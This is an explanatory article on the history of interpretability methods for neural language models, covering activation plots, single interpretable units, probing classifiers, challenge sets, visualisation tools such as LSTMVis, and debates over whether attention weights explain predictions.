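# Interpretability methods for neural language models: probing classifiers, challenge sets and activation visualisation

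## What were these methods meant to find out?

Interpretability methods for neural language models are used to find out what a network has learned about language from its training text. Three of them have the longest history. Researchers can watch the network's internal values change as it processes a sentence. They can train a small classifier to use those values to predict some property of the sentence, such as whether its subject is plural. They can also test the network on sentences that isolate one ability, without examining its internal values. The earliest such experiments date from the 1980s. Many of the best-known date from 2015 to 2018 and used networks that differ in an important way from those behind today's chatbots.

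### Language models and their parts

A language model gives every word w in its vocabulary a probability P(w | h), where the history h is the words so far. In a lecture at Linköping University, Heintz (2026) uses the opening "… and thanks for all the", after which "fish" has a probability of 0.70, "memories" 0.10 and "time" 0.02. Some models, such as Google's BERT (2018), instead fill in a missing word from the text on both sides. Current models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same.

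Training needs only text, without labels marking the nouns or subjects. The network predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the word that came next. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, so that the right word gets a slightly higher probability next time.

A neural network has one or more layers of hidden units between its input and output. Each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Each hidden unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. A layer's activations for one word or sentence form a representation, so a layer of 150 units gives a representation of 150 numbers. Activations change with every word, even though the weights are fixed after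 training. Most methods for studying the inside of a network are based on activations.

The models of 2015 to 2018 were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and keeps a running state. In the simplest version the hidden activations at step t are

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where x_t is the vector for the current word, h_{t−1} holds the hidden activations after the previous word, W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants and f is the non-linear function. Whatever the network retains of the earlier sentence has to fit into h_{t−1}, because it has no other access to words that have gone by. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates, which control how much of each memory cell to keep, overwrite or pass on. Gates make it easier to hold on to something over many words.

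Most of today's models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every word at every layer and combine these vectors by a mechanism called attention. For each position i, the layer computes positive weights a_ij that add up to one and uses them to form the mixture Σ_j a_ij v_j, where v_j is a vector derived from the word at position j. In a model that predicts the next word, j runs only over the current and earlier positions. Researchers therefore have to look for information in different places than in a recurrent network, where a fact about the third word that matters at the tenth must be present somewhere in the state at every step in between. In a transformer, that fact can stay at the third word's position until attention in a later layer carries it to the tenth.

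### Why the question arose

Earlier language systems used features that people had chosen and could name, such as parts of speech, word endings, syntactic categories and relations of meaning. An engineer could in principle look up how much weight the system gave to each. An end-to-end network turns text into an answer through intermediate numbers that have no such names. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe much of the analysis work as an attempt to find out how neural networks capture the concepts that once served as features. In a footnote, they doubt whether anyone could really interpret some of the older high-dimensional statistical models either.

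People also disagreed about whether interpretability mattered. Supporters cited accountability, trust, fairness, safety and reliability, while opponents argued that performance comes first. Linguists and psychologists were interested for a different reason: a network that learns grammar from raw text is relevant to how much grammar a learner needs to have built in.

### Two experiments from the 1980s and their successors

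The older work began with that last question. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn the root of a verb into its past tense. They wanted to show that behaviour can follow a rule without a stored rule behind it. Their network had 460 input units coding the sounds of the root, 460 output units coding the sounds of the past tense, and no hidden units. It trained first on ten very common verbs, eight of which were irregular, and then on those ten plus 410 more, most of them regular. At first it did well on the irregular verbs. When the 410 were added, it began to favour regularised forms such as "gived" over "gave", and recovered only gradually. Children go through a similar dip, although Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that the network's vocabulary changed more abruptly than a child's does.

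So far they had tested only the network's behaviour. Its 460 × 460 weights, over 200,000 in total, were too many to read, so they built a toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs to see how it worked. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output copies the first two and swaps the last, so that 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. After the network was trained on the eighteen possible patterns, the rule was visible in the table of weights, where input 7 pushes output 7 down by about 50 and output 8 up by about as much. They then made 1-4-7 an exception that should stay 1-4-7. The network first "regularised" it to 1-4-8, but over several hundred more rounds of training it built extra connections from units 1 and 4 that corrected the output.

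Rumelhart and McClelland compared their network to a honeycomb, whose hexagons follow a rule that isn't written anywhere in the wax. Linguists who believed in stored rules objected at length. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought the debate had no clear winner, but that the study of language had clearly absorbed the model's core ideas.

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, trained small recurrent networks, of the kind in the formula above, to predict the next item in a sequence. One network received 4,963 letters of simple English with no spaces. Its error jumped at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, so the error curve alone gave a rough guide to where words begin. The guide was only rough because common sequences that ran across two words could look like a single unit.

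Elman trained a larger network, with 150 hidden units, on 10,000 two- and three-word sentences made from 29 words. Each word was encoded as a string of zeros with a single 1, so nothing in the input marked "dragon" as more like "lion" than like "smash". After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden activations at every word, which gave 27,354 vectors. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering, a procedure that joins the most similar items first and then joins the groups until they form a single tree. The tree split into verbs and nouns. Verbs divided by whether they take an object, and nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals and food separate from breakable things.

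A colleague, Tony Plate, pointed out that averaging each word's activations might produce such a tree even in a network that had learned nothing. Hidden activations depend on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow the same sorts of words as other nouns, so their averages will look alike. Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors without averaging, and found the same overall tree, with no instance of a word on another word's branch. This removed the averaging, but he did not report the more direct check of clustering the activations of an untrained network. In a further test, he replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", and allowed no further learning. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been. Training had never changed the weights from the new word's input unit, so its place in the tree must have come from the context. Elman took this as a sign that the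 network could handle a new word sensibly, but it also shows how much of the tree the preceding words can account for.

The plots of activation over time came a year later. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used sentences with relative clauses, so that a verb could sit some way from its subject. The network had 70 hidden units, too many to look at together. He therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of vectors varies most, and plotted the network's position along one direction at a time, word by word. The second component turned out to track whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared these two sentences, neither of which had occurred in training:

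- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

The two curves separate at the first word. They stay apart through "who boys chase", which is identical in both sentences and irrelevant to the main verb, and come together after the main verb, when whether the subject is singular or plural no longer matters for prediction. The network contained something close to a grammatical feature, although it had never been given one.

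Elman found the component by looking through many of them, and he did not alter it to see whether the predictions changed. His language had only 23 vocabulary items, and the encoding of nested clauses degraded after about three levels. He wrote that the work had barely scratched the surface of natural language and left out meaning altogether.

### The 2018 survey

By the late 2010s, neural networks trained on real text had replaced most of the older systems, and studies of how these networks worked internally had multiplied. Belinkov and Glass finished their survey of these studies in December 2018, and a journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in 2019. A companion website, *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP* (2019), sorts the studies into tables by categories such as the part of the network examined, the linguistic property sought and the method used.

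Three of the survey's five main themes match the methods above: finding linguistic information in a network, visualisation, and challenge sets. Work on the first mostly uses probing classifiers, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a frozen network's representations. Much of the material concerns machine translation, which was then the most prominent use of neural networks in language.

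The fourth theme is adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so as to make a network fail. Given an input x that the network f assigns to class l, the attacker looks for the closest x′ that gets a different class:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′, l′ ≠ l

Adversarial changes work well on images because an attacker can shift every pixel by an invisible amount. This is harder with text, because there is no obvious measure of distance between two sentences and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Some researchers shifted a word's vector and then substituted the real word with the nearest vector. Others imitated typing errors, which needs no access to the network's weights. Readers can see both kinds of change, and either may alter the meaning, so Belinkov and Glass called for more human judgements of whether an altered sentence is still grammatical and close to the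 original.

The fifth theme, explaining predictions, concerns why a model gives a particular output for a particular input. For example, researchers had trained systems to pick out the part of a review that justified classifying it as "positive". Belinkov and Glass thought there was little work in this area, and noted that identifying part of the input reveals little about the model's internal computation.

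Their conclusion lists five gaps. Probing had become standard practice without a theoretical basis or enough evidence on how the probing task relates to the task the network was trained for. Evaluation of the methods was often limited or qualitative, especially for visualisation, where the evidence might be only a few well-chosen pictures. Few studies explained individual predictions. Most work dealt with English, except in translation, which necessarily involves other languages. Challenge sets mostly covered two tasks, translation and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

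Perhaps the most serious worry, which the survey raises earlier and not in that list, is that most of the studies measured correlation between a network's activations and some linguistic property. Few tested whether the property, as encoded in those activations, affected the output.

The grouping has lasted better than the state of the art it described. Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020), in *Tutorial Proposal*, taught much the same families as structural analysis, behavioural studies and visualisation, and complained that the field still had no common framework. Textbooks have been slow to cover interpretability. The August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a leading textbook, contains about half of a planned chapter on the subject.

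### One sentence, three questions

A single example makes the difference between the methods easier to see. It comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*:

The keys to the cabinet are on the table.

An English verb must match its subject in number, so "keys" takes "are". But the noun next to the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen and colleagues call a noun that stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number an agreement attractor. Attractors matter because a network can get most ordinary sentences right with a crude rule such as "agree with the most recent noun", which here wrongly gives "is". People make this mistake too. Bock and Miller (1991) cite the spoken sentence "The time for fun and games are over."

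To predict "are" reliably, a network must identify the subject, however many words separate it from the verb. A model that sees only a fixed number of preceding words cannot do this when the subject is further back. A recurrent network could in principle, but in 2016 researchers did not know whether training on ordinary text would teach it to.

A researcher who watches activations wants to know whether anything inside the network visibly keeps track of "keys". For example, a hidden unit might take one value after a plural subject and another after a singular one, and hold it past "cabinet" until the verb. Elman's second component behaved this way, though it was a direction across many units. Later researchers hoped to find single units that were as easy to interpret, and sometimes did, as with a famous cell that tracked the length of a line of text.

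Researchers use a probe to find out whether a network's representations contain a piece of information, whether or not it is visible. For example, they collect the representations at the word before the verb from thousands of sentences and train a classifier to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. If the classifier does well on new sentences, grammatical number can be decoded from the representations.

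A challenge set ignores the inside and compares two probabilities:

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

If the inequality holds across many sentences with attractors, the network behaves as though it respects agreement, by whatever route.

The answers need not match. A network may predict "are" every time and have no single unit that tracks grammatical number, because the information is spread over hundreds of units. A probe may recover "plural" from a network that then predicts "is". A network may also predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" for a reason unrelated to subjects, for instance because "keys" and "are" often occur close together in its training text.

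## What can be learned by watching a single hidden unit?

Elman plotted directions that ran across many hidden units in a network trained on an artificial language. Twenty-four years later, *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) examined individual units in LSTMs trained on a novel and on computer code. Some units were easy to interpret. The activation of one fell steadily over each line of text, and another switched on inside quotation marks. The pictures of these units became famous, but much of the paper's evidence comes from measuring the networks' predictions.

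### How an LSTM cell holds a value

Each cell in an LSTM has a memory, which is a single number c. Four other numbers determine what happens to c at each step. The network computes all four from the current input x_t and the previous hidden activations h_{t−1} (leaving out the constants):

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1})

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1})

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1})

g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1})

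The function σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. The cell then updates its memory and passes a value on to the rest of the network:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate i sets how much of the new value g the cell adds. The output gate o sets how much of the memory reaches other cells and the prediction. In a network with several layers, each layer above the first receives the h of the layer below as its input.

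It is easy to design a cell by hand that records whether the current character is inside a quotation. At an opening quotation mark, f is near 0 and i and g are near 1, so c becomes about 1. At every ordinary character, f is near 1 and i is near 0, so c keeps its value. At the closing mark, f and i are both near 0, so c returns to about 0. If the text uses the same mark for opening and closing, the gates must also depend on h_{t−1}, because the character alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes the quotation. Nobody had shown that a network trained on real text would learn anything like this.

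### Colouring the text

Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks to predict the next character. They chose one text with little formal structure and one with a great deal. The first was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English. The second was the source code of the Linux kernel. They shuffled its files and joined them into one text of 6.2 million characters. Characters suit this kind of study because anyone can see where a bracket opens or a line ends.

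The researcher runs a trained network over a passage and records c for one cell at every character, then prints the passage with each character coloured by tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. If the colours follow a recognisable feature of the text, that feature is a candidate for what the cell tracks. If not, the researcher moves on to another cell. These plots are called heatmaps, and they work for other networks too. One in the survey by Belinkov and Glass shows a unit whose value follows the position of a word in its sentence.

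The colour scale hides some changes in the memory's value. A fall from 5 to 3 barely changes the colour, because tanh is above 0.99 at both values, so the value can change considerably within a patch of solid blue.

In the *War and Peace* network, one cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the line break. This helps the network predict line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in the file. (Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much later transformer, also tracks line length, but not in a single unit.) Other cells switched on inside quotations, inside the brackets after an "if" in the code, or inside comments and strings. Another cell's activation rose as the code became more deeply indented.

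The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, which is longer than any connection the network could learn directly from its errors. During training, a program traces each prediction error back through earlier steps to work out how to adjust the weights. Karpathy and colleagues, like most people at the time, stopped this tracing after 100 characters to save computation. They suggested that such cells develop on shorter quotations and then also work on longer ones. This is plausible, since holding a value for one more character takes the same gate settings at the 200th character as at the 20th, but they did not test it.

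### What the gates were doing

Karpathy and colleagues also examined the gates, because a colour plot does not show how a cell keeps its value. They called a gate "left-saturated" when its value was below 0.1 and "right-saturated" when it was above 0.9, and measured how much of the time each gate spent in each state on the test text. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so the cells they control lose very little of their stored value as they add new input to it. No forget gate stayed near 0 throughout, so no cell responded only to the current character. No output gate stayed fully open or fully shut. Gates in the first layer mostly took values between the two thresholds, unlike those in the two layers above, and Karpathy and colleagues said they struggled to explain why.

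A forget gate above 0.9 does not necessarily mean a long memory. If the gate stays at 0.9 and nothing new is added to the cell, the cell keeps 12% of its value after 20 characters and practically nothing after 230. To keep 79% over 230 characters, the gate has to stay at 0.999. The threshold therefore groups together cells with very different memory spans. However, these statistics cover all the gates, so they do not depend on someone choosing good examples.

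### Did the networks use distant text?

The cells would matter little if the networks predicted no better than a model without them. Karpathy and colleagues compared the networks with an n-gram model, which estimates the next character from how often each character followed the same preceding characters in the training text. The largest n-gram model could use only the previous 20 characters.

The comparison scores each model by cross-entropy, the average of −log P over all the characters in the test text, where P is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. Lower is better. On *War and Peace*, the 20-gram model scored 1.195 and the best LSTM, the type of network in the cell pictures, scored 1.082. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 30% and 34% for the right character. The best recurrent network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative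 of the LSTM, which scored only slightly better at 1.077. On the kernel code, the 20-gram model scored 0.889 and the LSTM 0.840. The n-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest networks 11 megabytes.

This only weakly supports the idea that the networks used text more than 20 characters back. On *War and Peace* the n-gram model had stopped improving at about seven characters, probably because most longer strings occur too rarely to give reliable counts. It may have done worse than the networks because it made poor use of nearby text. Karpathy and colleagues also pointed out that the model's method of handling rare strings was designed for words and may not suit characters.

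A test on closing braces is more convincing. In the kernel code, "{" opens a block and "}" closes it, sometimes hundreds of characters later. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the test text by their distance from the opening brace, and averaged the probability that each model gave them. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Beyond that, the opening brace fell outside the n-gram model's context, and the probability from that model stayed roughly flat. The LSTM's advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank, though it persisted at longer distances. It is hard to explain why the advantage grew once the opening brace was outside the n-gram model's context unless the LSTM retained some information about the brace.

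The LSTM was also clearly better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, which is consistent with its having a cell that tracks line length. But Karpathy and colleagues never switched that cell off to see whether the advantage disappeared, so the link between the cell's visualised activity and the better predictions remains a reasonable guess.

### Which errors remained, and what scale did about them

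The best LSTM still gave the right character a probability below 0.5 in 42% of cases on *War and Peace*, about 140,000 characters in all. Karpathy and colleagues counted each of these as an error and sorted them with a series of "oracles", rules that each remove one kind of error from the count:

| Errors removed, in order | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| An n-gram model using at most nine characters got it right | 18% |
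| The word had appeared recently in the text | 6% |
| The word was rare or absent in the training text | 9% |
| The character followed a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |

The remaining 30% or so were punctuation errors and errors with no obvious pattern. An error that fits two categories is counted under whichever oracle comes first, so the shares would change with the order.

The second row came from an odd failure. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", a network that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" would almost always fail on the second in nearly the same way, even though the first occurrence ought to have made the second much easier to predict. Karpathy and colleagues suggested letting the model attend to its recent history while making a prediction.

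They then repeated the count with a smaller network, which had about 50,000 parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts) instead of 1.3 million. It made 44,000 more errors, 36,000 of which the short n-gram models could have avoided, so scaling up had mostly improved the use of nearby text. They took this as some evidence that progress would need new designs as well as bigger networks.

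This has held up fairly well, though a comparison that stopped at 1.3 million parameters was limited evidence. The transformer, which attends to earlier text, was such a new design. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that LSTMs matched transformers on words near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there is more earlier text to use. It also found that larger transformers gained more from that earlier text than smaller ones did. So with a suitable design, scale did help with more than short-range prediction.

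Recurrent networks also remained viable. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTMs, a redesigned LSTM, by training 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. For the same amount of computation, the xLSTMs had lower loss across the whole range. One of the researchers is Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM. The loss is not broken down by distance, so we cannot tell from this result which of the 2015 errors went away, but it fits the view that the design needed to change.

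### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI reported a unit that tracks sentiment, which is more abstract than visible features of text such as brackets and line breaks. They trained a variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews, over 38 billion bytes of text. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and learned only to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always one character. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

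They found the unit by training a simple classifier, not by browsing through colour plots. They ran the network over each review and trained the classifier to predict whether the review was positive or negative from the 4,096 cell values after the last character. A penalty during training pushed unnecessary weights to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and one stood out. On film reviews from the website IMDB, this unit's final values formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between the groups classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

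In the later colour plots from OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), words such as "best" and "horrendous" cause large jumps in the unit's value. The value also changes by a large amount at the ends of sentences. In one review that complains of something getting "lost in the film", it drops after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

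Radford and colleagues then intervened on the unit, which the 2015 study had not done. They held it at +1 or −1 throughout while the network generated reviews. One review generated at +1 began "Best hammock ever!", while another generated at −1 included "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect. One review from the negative setting opens with "Great little item" before turning negative, and Radford and colleagues thought this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The intervention shows that changing the unit can change what the network writes, but they printed samples without scoring them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

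They also concluded that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in this one unit, because the other 4,095 added only 0.58 percentage points. That does not follow. The others might add little because they contain the same information over again. The way to find out is to take the unit away, as Donnelly and Roegiest did in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They trained new classifiers with all the units, with only the sentiment unit, and with every unit except that one:

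| Test reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Removing the unit made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose slightly on the first set. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit alone. The comparison favours the larger groups, but it is a fair test of the claim that one unit contains nearly all the information.

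When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with its positive and negative ends swapped, so the original unit was no accident. Removing the unit from the classifier's input showed that other units also carry information about sentiment. But because they did not remove it from the language model itself, the experiment does not show whether the network needs this unit to predict the next character of an angry review.

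They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review in the Stanford set reduced accuracy with all the units from about 92% to 52%, roughly what guessing would give. The cell values after the last character depend heavily on how the text ends. Averaging the values over the whole review made the classifier much less vulnerable to such additions, but somewhat less accurate on the shorter reviews.

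*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of later models, a single direction in the activations mostly captures sentiment, and that intervening on that direction affects the output. A direction can run across many units, so a model may represent sentiment this way without having a sentiment neuron.

### Searching for more examples

A colour plot covers a few hundred characters, so it can't show whether a cell that seems to mark quotations also switches on for other things elsewhere in the text. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues at Harvard built *LSTMVis* (2016), an interactive tool for checking this. It can follow a single cell, but it mostly works with groups of cells that switch on together.

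The user starts by selecting a phrase, for instance "a little prince", and setting a threshold ℓ. The tool picks out every cell whose value is at least ℓ at each word of the phrase. The user can also require the cells to be below ℓ on the word before or the word after, which leaves only the cells that switch on for this phrase in particular. Call the resulting set S₁. For any other stretch of text, from word a to word b, the tool can work out the matching set

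S₂ = {cells c : h_{t,c} ≥ ℓ for every t from a to b}

The tool ranks the stretches by how many cells S₁ and S₂ have in common, and breaks ties in favour of stretches with fewer extra cells. The user sees the best 50 matches, optionally with labels such as each word's part of speech. If the cells represent the property the user has in mind, the matches should share it. If the matches don't, the user can drop the idea or refine it.

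Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", every match was another noun phrase, although the matches began with different words. Selecting "has invited", the start of a verb phrase, returned other verb phrases.

They wrote that the tool was meant to provide clues and could not confirm or rule out such a hypothesis. So they worked outside the tool and computed the set of active cells for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the data. A plot of the results separated the two kinds of phrase. This is better evidence than the 50 matches because it includes phrases that nobody would have chosen as illustrations.

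Using the tool, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single cell they could interpret in networks trained on text, apart from cells for quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in a network trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, they found single cells that switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. They put this difference down to the more regular long-range structure of the songs.

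### From clues to evidence

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) repeated the 2015 plots on a network small enough to show in full, a GRU with 15 hidden units trained to work out sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)). Two of the units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting. From the plots alone, both seemed to keep track of the operation. But Hupkes and colleagues also plotted the weights that turn the hidden units into the answer, and these showed that one of the two units had a clear effect on the answer while the other had little direct effect. The second unit might still have mattered indirectly, by influencing other units at the next step, but the plot of its activations could not show whether it did.

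Researchers have compared the search for meaningful cells to looking for a needle in a haystack. No one can check every cell by eye over thousands of sentences, and watching single cells misses anything that several encode together. The cells people do find are also a selected group. In 2015, Karpathy roughly estimated that 5% of cells did something interpretable. An LSTM with three layers of 512 has 1,536 cells, so a few may match a pattern in one passage by luck. Even the sentiment plots involved some selection, because Radford and colleagues picked their six reviews at random from 100 "high contrast" ones.

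A count over new text would show whether the pattern was luck. For the quotation cell, it would give the share of characters inside quotations where the cell is on, and the share outside where it is off. Karpathy and colleagues wrote that such cells were reliable but gave no figures of this kind. Without them, a coloured passage shows only that a cell correlates with a property of the text in the passages someone inspected, and that person chose the cell because its pattern was clear.

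## When does a picture of a network's activity mislead?

Karpathy and colleagues supported their claims about their most famous cells with a few coloured passages of text, which was normal practice. In their survey, Belinkov and Glass named only three studies that had asked people to evaluate visualisations for language. One of the three shows how such an evaluation can work, but also that it may prove little.

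### Asking people to judge the pictures

In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) proposed drawing a tree over a sentence and scoring each phrase by how far it pushes the prediction towards "positive" or "negative". In "not very good", for example, "very good" scores as strongly positive and the whole phrase as negative. They compared the tree with three other scoring methods by showing the results to eleven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning class.

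The students saw explanations from two networks, one of which Singh and colleagues had damaged, and had to pick the more accurate one. For film reviews, the researchers scrambled a quarter of the damaged network's weights, which cut its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question included one example that only the damaged network got right and one that only the other got right, so the students couldn't choose based on which network gave the correct answer.

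On film reviews, the students beat guessing with only two of the four methods, the tree and the phrase-scoring method it is based on. The difference between these two was not statistically significant. On photographs, only the tree beat guessing, and its lead over the other methods could have been due to chance (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15).

The students also ranked four explanations of the same correct prediction by how much each made them trust the network. The tree ranked clearly highest for both film reviews and photographs. This ranking measures how persuasive a picture is, and a misleading picture can be persuasive. Asking the students to pick the better network is a more useful test because their answers can be wrong.

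### One unit, several meanings

Researchers often try to work out what a hidden unit does by listing the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT's last layer and found that what a unit appeared to do depended on where the sentences came from. They used the layer's 768 activations at a marker that BERT places at the start of each text. Researchers often treat these activations as a summary of the whole text.

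Unit 221 appeared to respond to something different in each of three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most asked about the meaning of a song, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. The top sentences from novels described characters handling small objects, such as pulling a document out of a briefcase or taking a business card from a pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have reached a clear conclusion about the unit that the other two contradicted.

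To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared any property. Some sets were the top ten for a unit. Others were the top ten for a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of all 768 units, and the rest were ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top or random sentences. Two people judged each set:

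| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

The last row shows that the annotators did not see patterns everywhere, so the patterns in the top sentences were real. But they changed with the dataset, and each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The middle row is a bigger problem for interpreting single units, because the top sentences for a random direction looked just as meaningful as those for a unit, even though there was no reason to expect a random direction to mean something.

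Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each of the four datasets occupies its own region of the representation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and share a subject, even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction lie elsewhere and share a different subject. Many of the top-ten sentences were unusual, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

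Annotators contributed too. One found a pattern in 56% of the directions they looked at, while another reported 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five bands by a unit's activation and counted 915 common words in each band. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of unit–word pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the bands. Only 1.9% did so in all four, so most trends found in one dataset did not hold in all the others. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four, so the few trends that held throughout are probably genuine.

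### Attention maps

An attention map shows which parts of the input a network draws on, so it seems closer to an explanation than a list of sentences. The idea began in translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector h_j for each English word instead, and built a fresh mixture of them for each French word i:

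c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The score e_ij measures how well English position j fits the next French word. A small network, trained together with the rest of the model, computes it from h_j and the state of the translation so far. The second formula turns the scores into weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Bahdanau and colleagues displayed the weights as a grid, with the English words along the top, the French words down the side and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lie on the diagonal because English and French mostly use the same word order. The bright squares run the other way for "European Economic Area" because the French, "zone économique européenne", reverses the order. When "the man" becomes "l'homme", both English words get weight for the French article, as they should,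 because the article's form depends on the noun. They picked three of their four sentences at random from those with 10 to 20 words and no unknown words, which was better practice than most.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) measured how often the input word with the largest attention weight matched the one a standard word-alignment program chose. In five of six language directions, the two matched 72% to 78% of the time. From German to English, they matched only 14.9% of the time, because the weights seemed to fall one position away from the right word. The translations were still good, and the paper does not explain the shift.

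A shift like this is possible because h_j carries information about the surrounding words as well as word j. The network that computes h_j processes the whole sentence in both directions. A bright square shows that the network used the vector at that position, but the useful information in the vector may have come from a neighbouring word.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers soon used attention weights to explain classifications too. For example, they would highlight the words with the largest weights in a film review as the reason for a "negative" prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both claims on LSTMs with a single attention layer, using film reviews, news,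 tweets and hospital records, as well as question answering and natural language inference tasks.

The first test compared attention's ranking of the words with the rankings from two other measures. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's input, and "leave-one-out" measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the IMDB film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and the gradient and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ between attention and the gradient was only 0.08 to 0.13.

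In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention's agreement with the gradient was about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the disagreement comes from how a recurrent network mixes words together before attention is applied. Jain and Wallace also found that the gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention did with either, but they warned against treating these measures as the truth. *Order in the Court* (2021), which examines how prone explanation methods are to disagreement, gives another reason for that caution.

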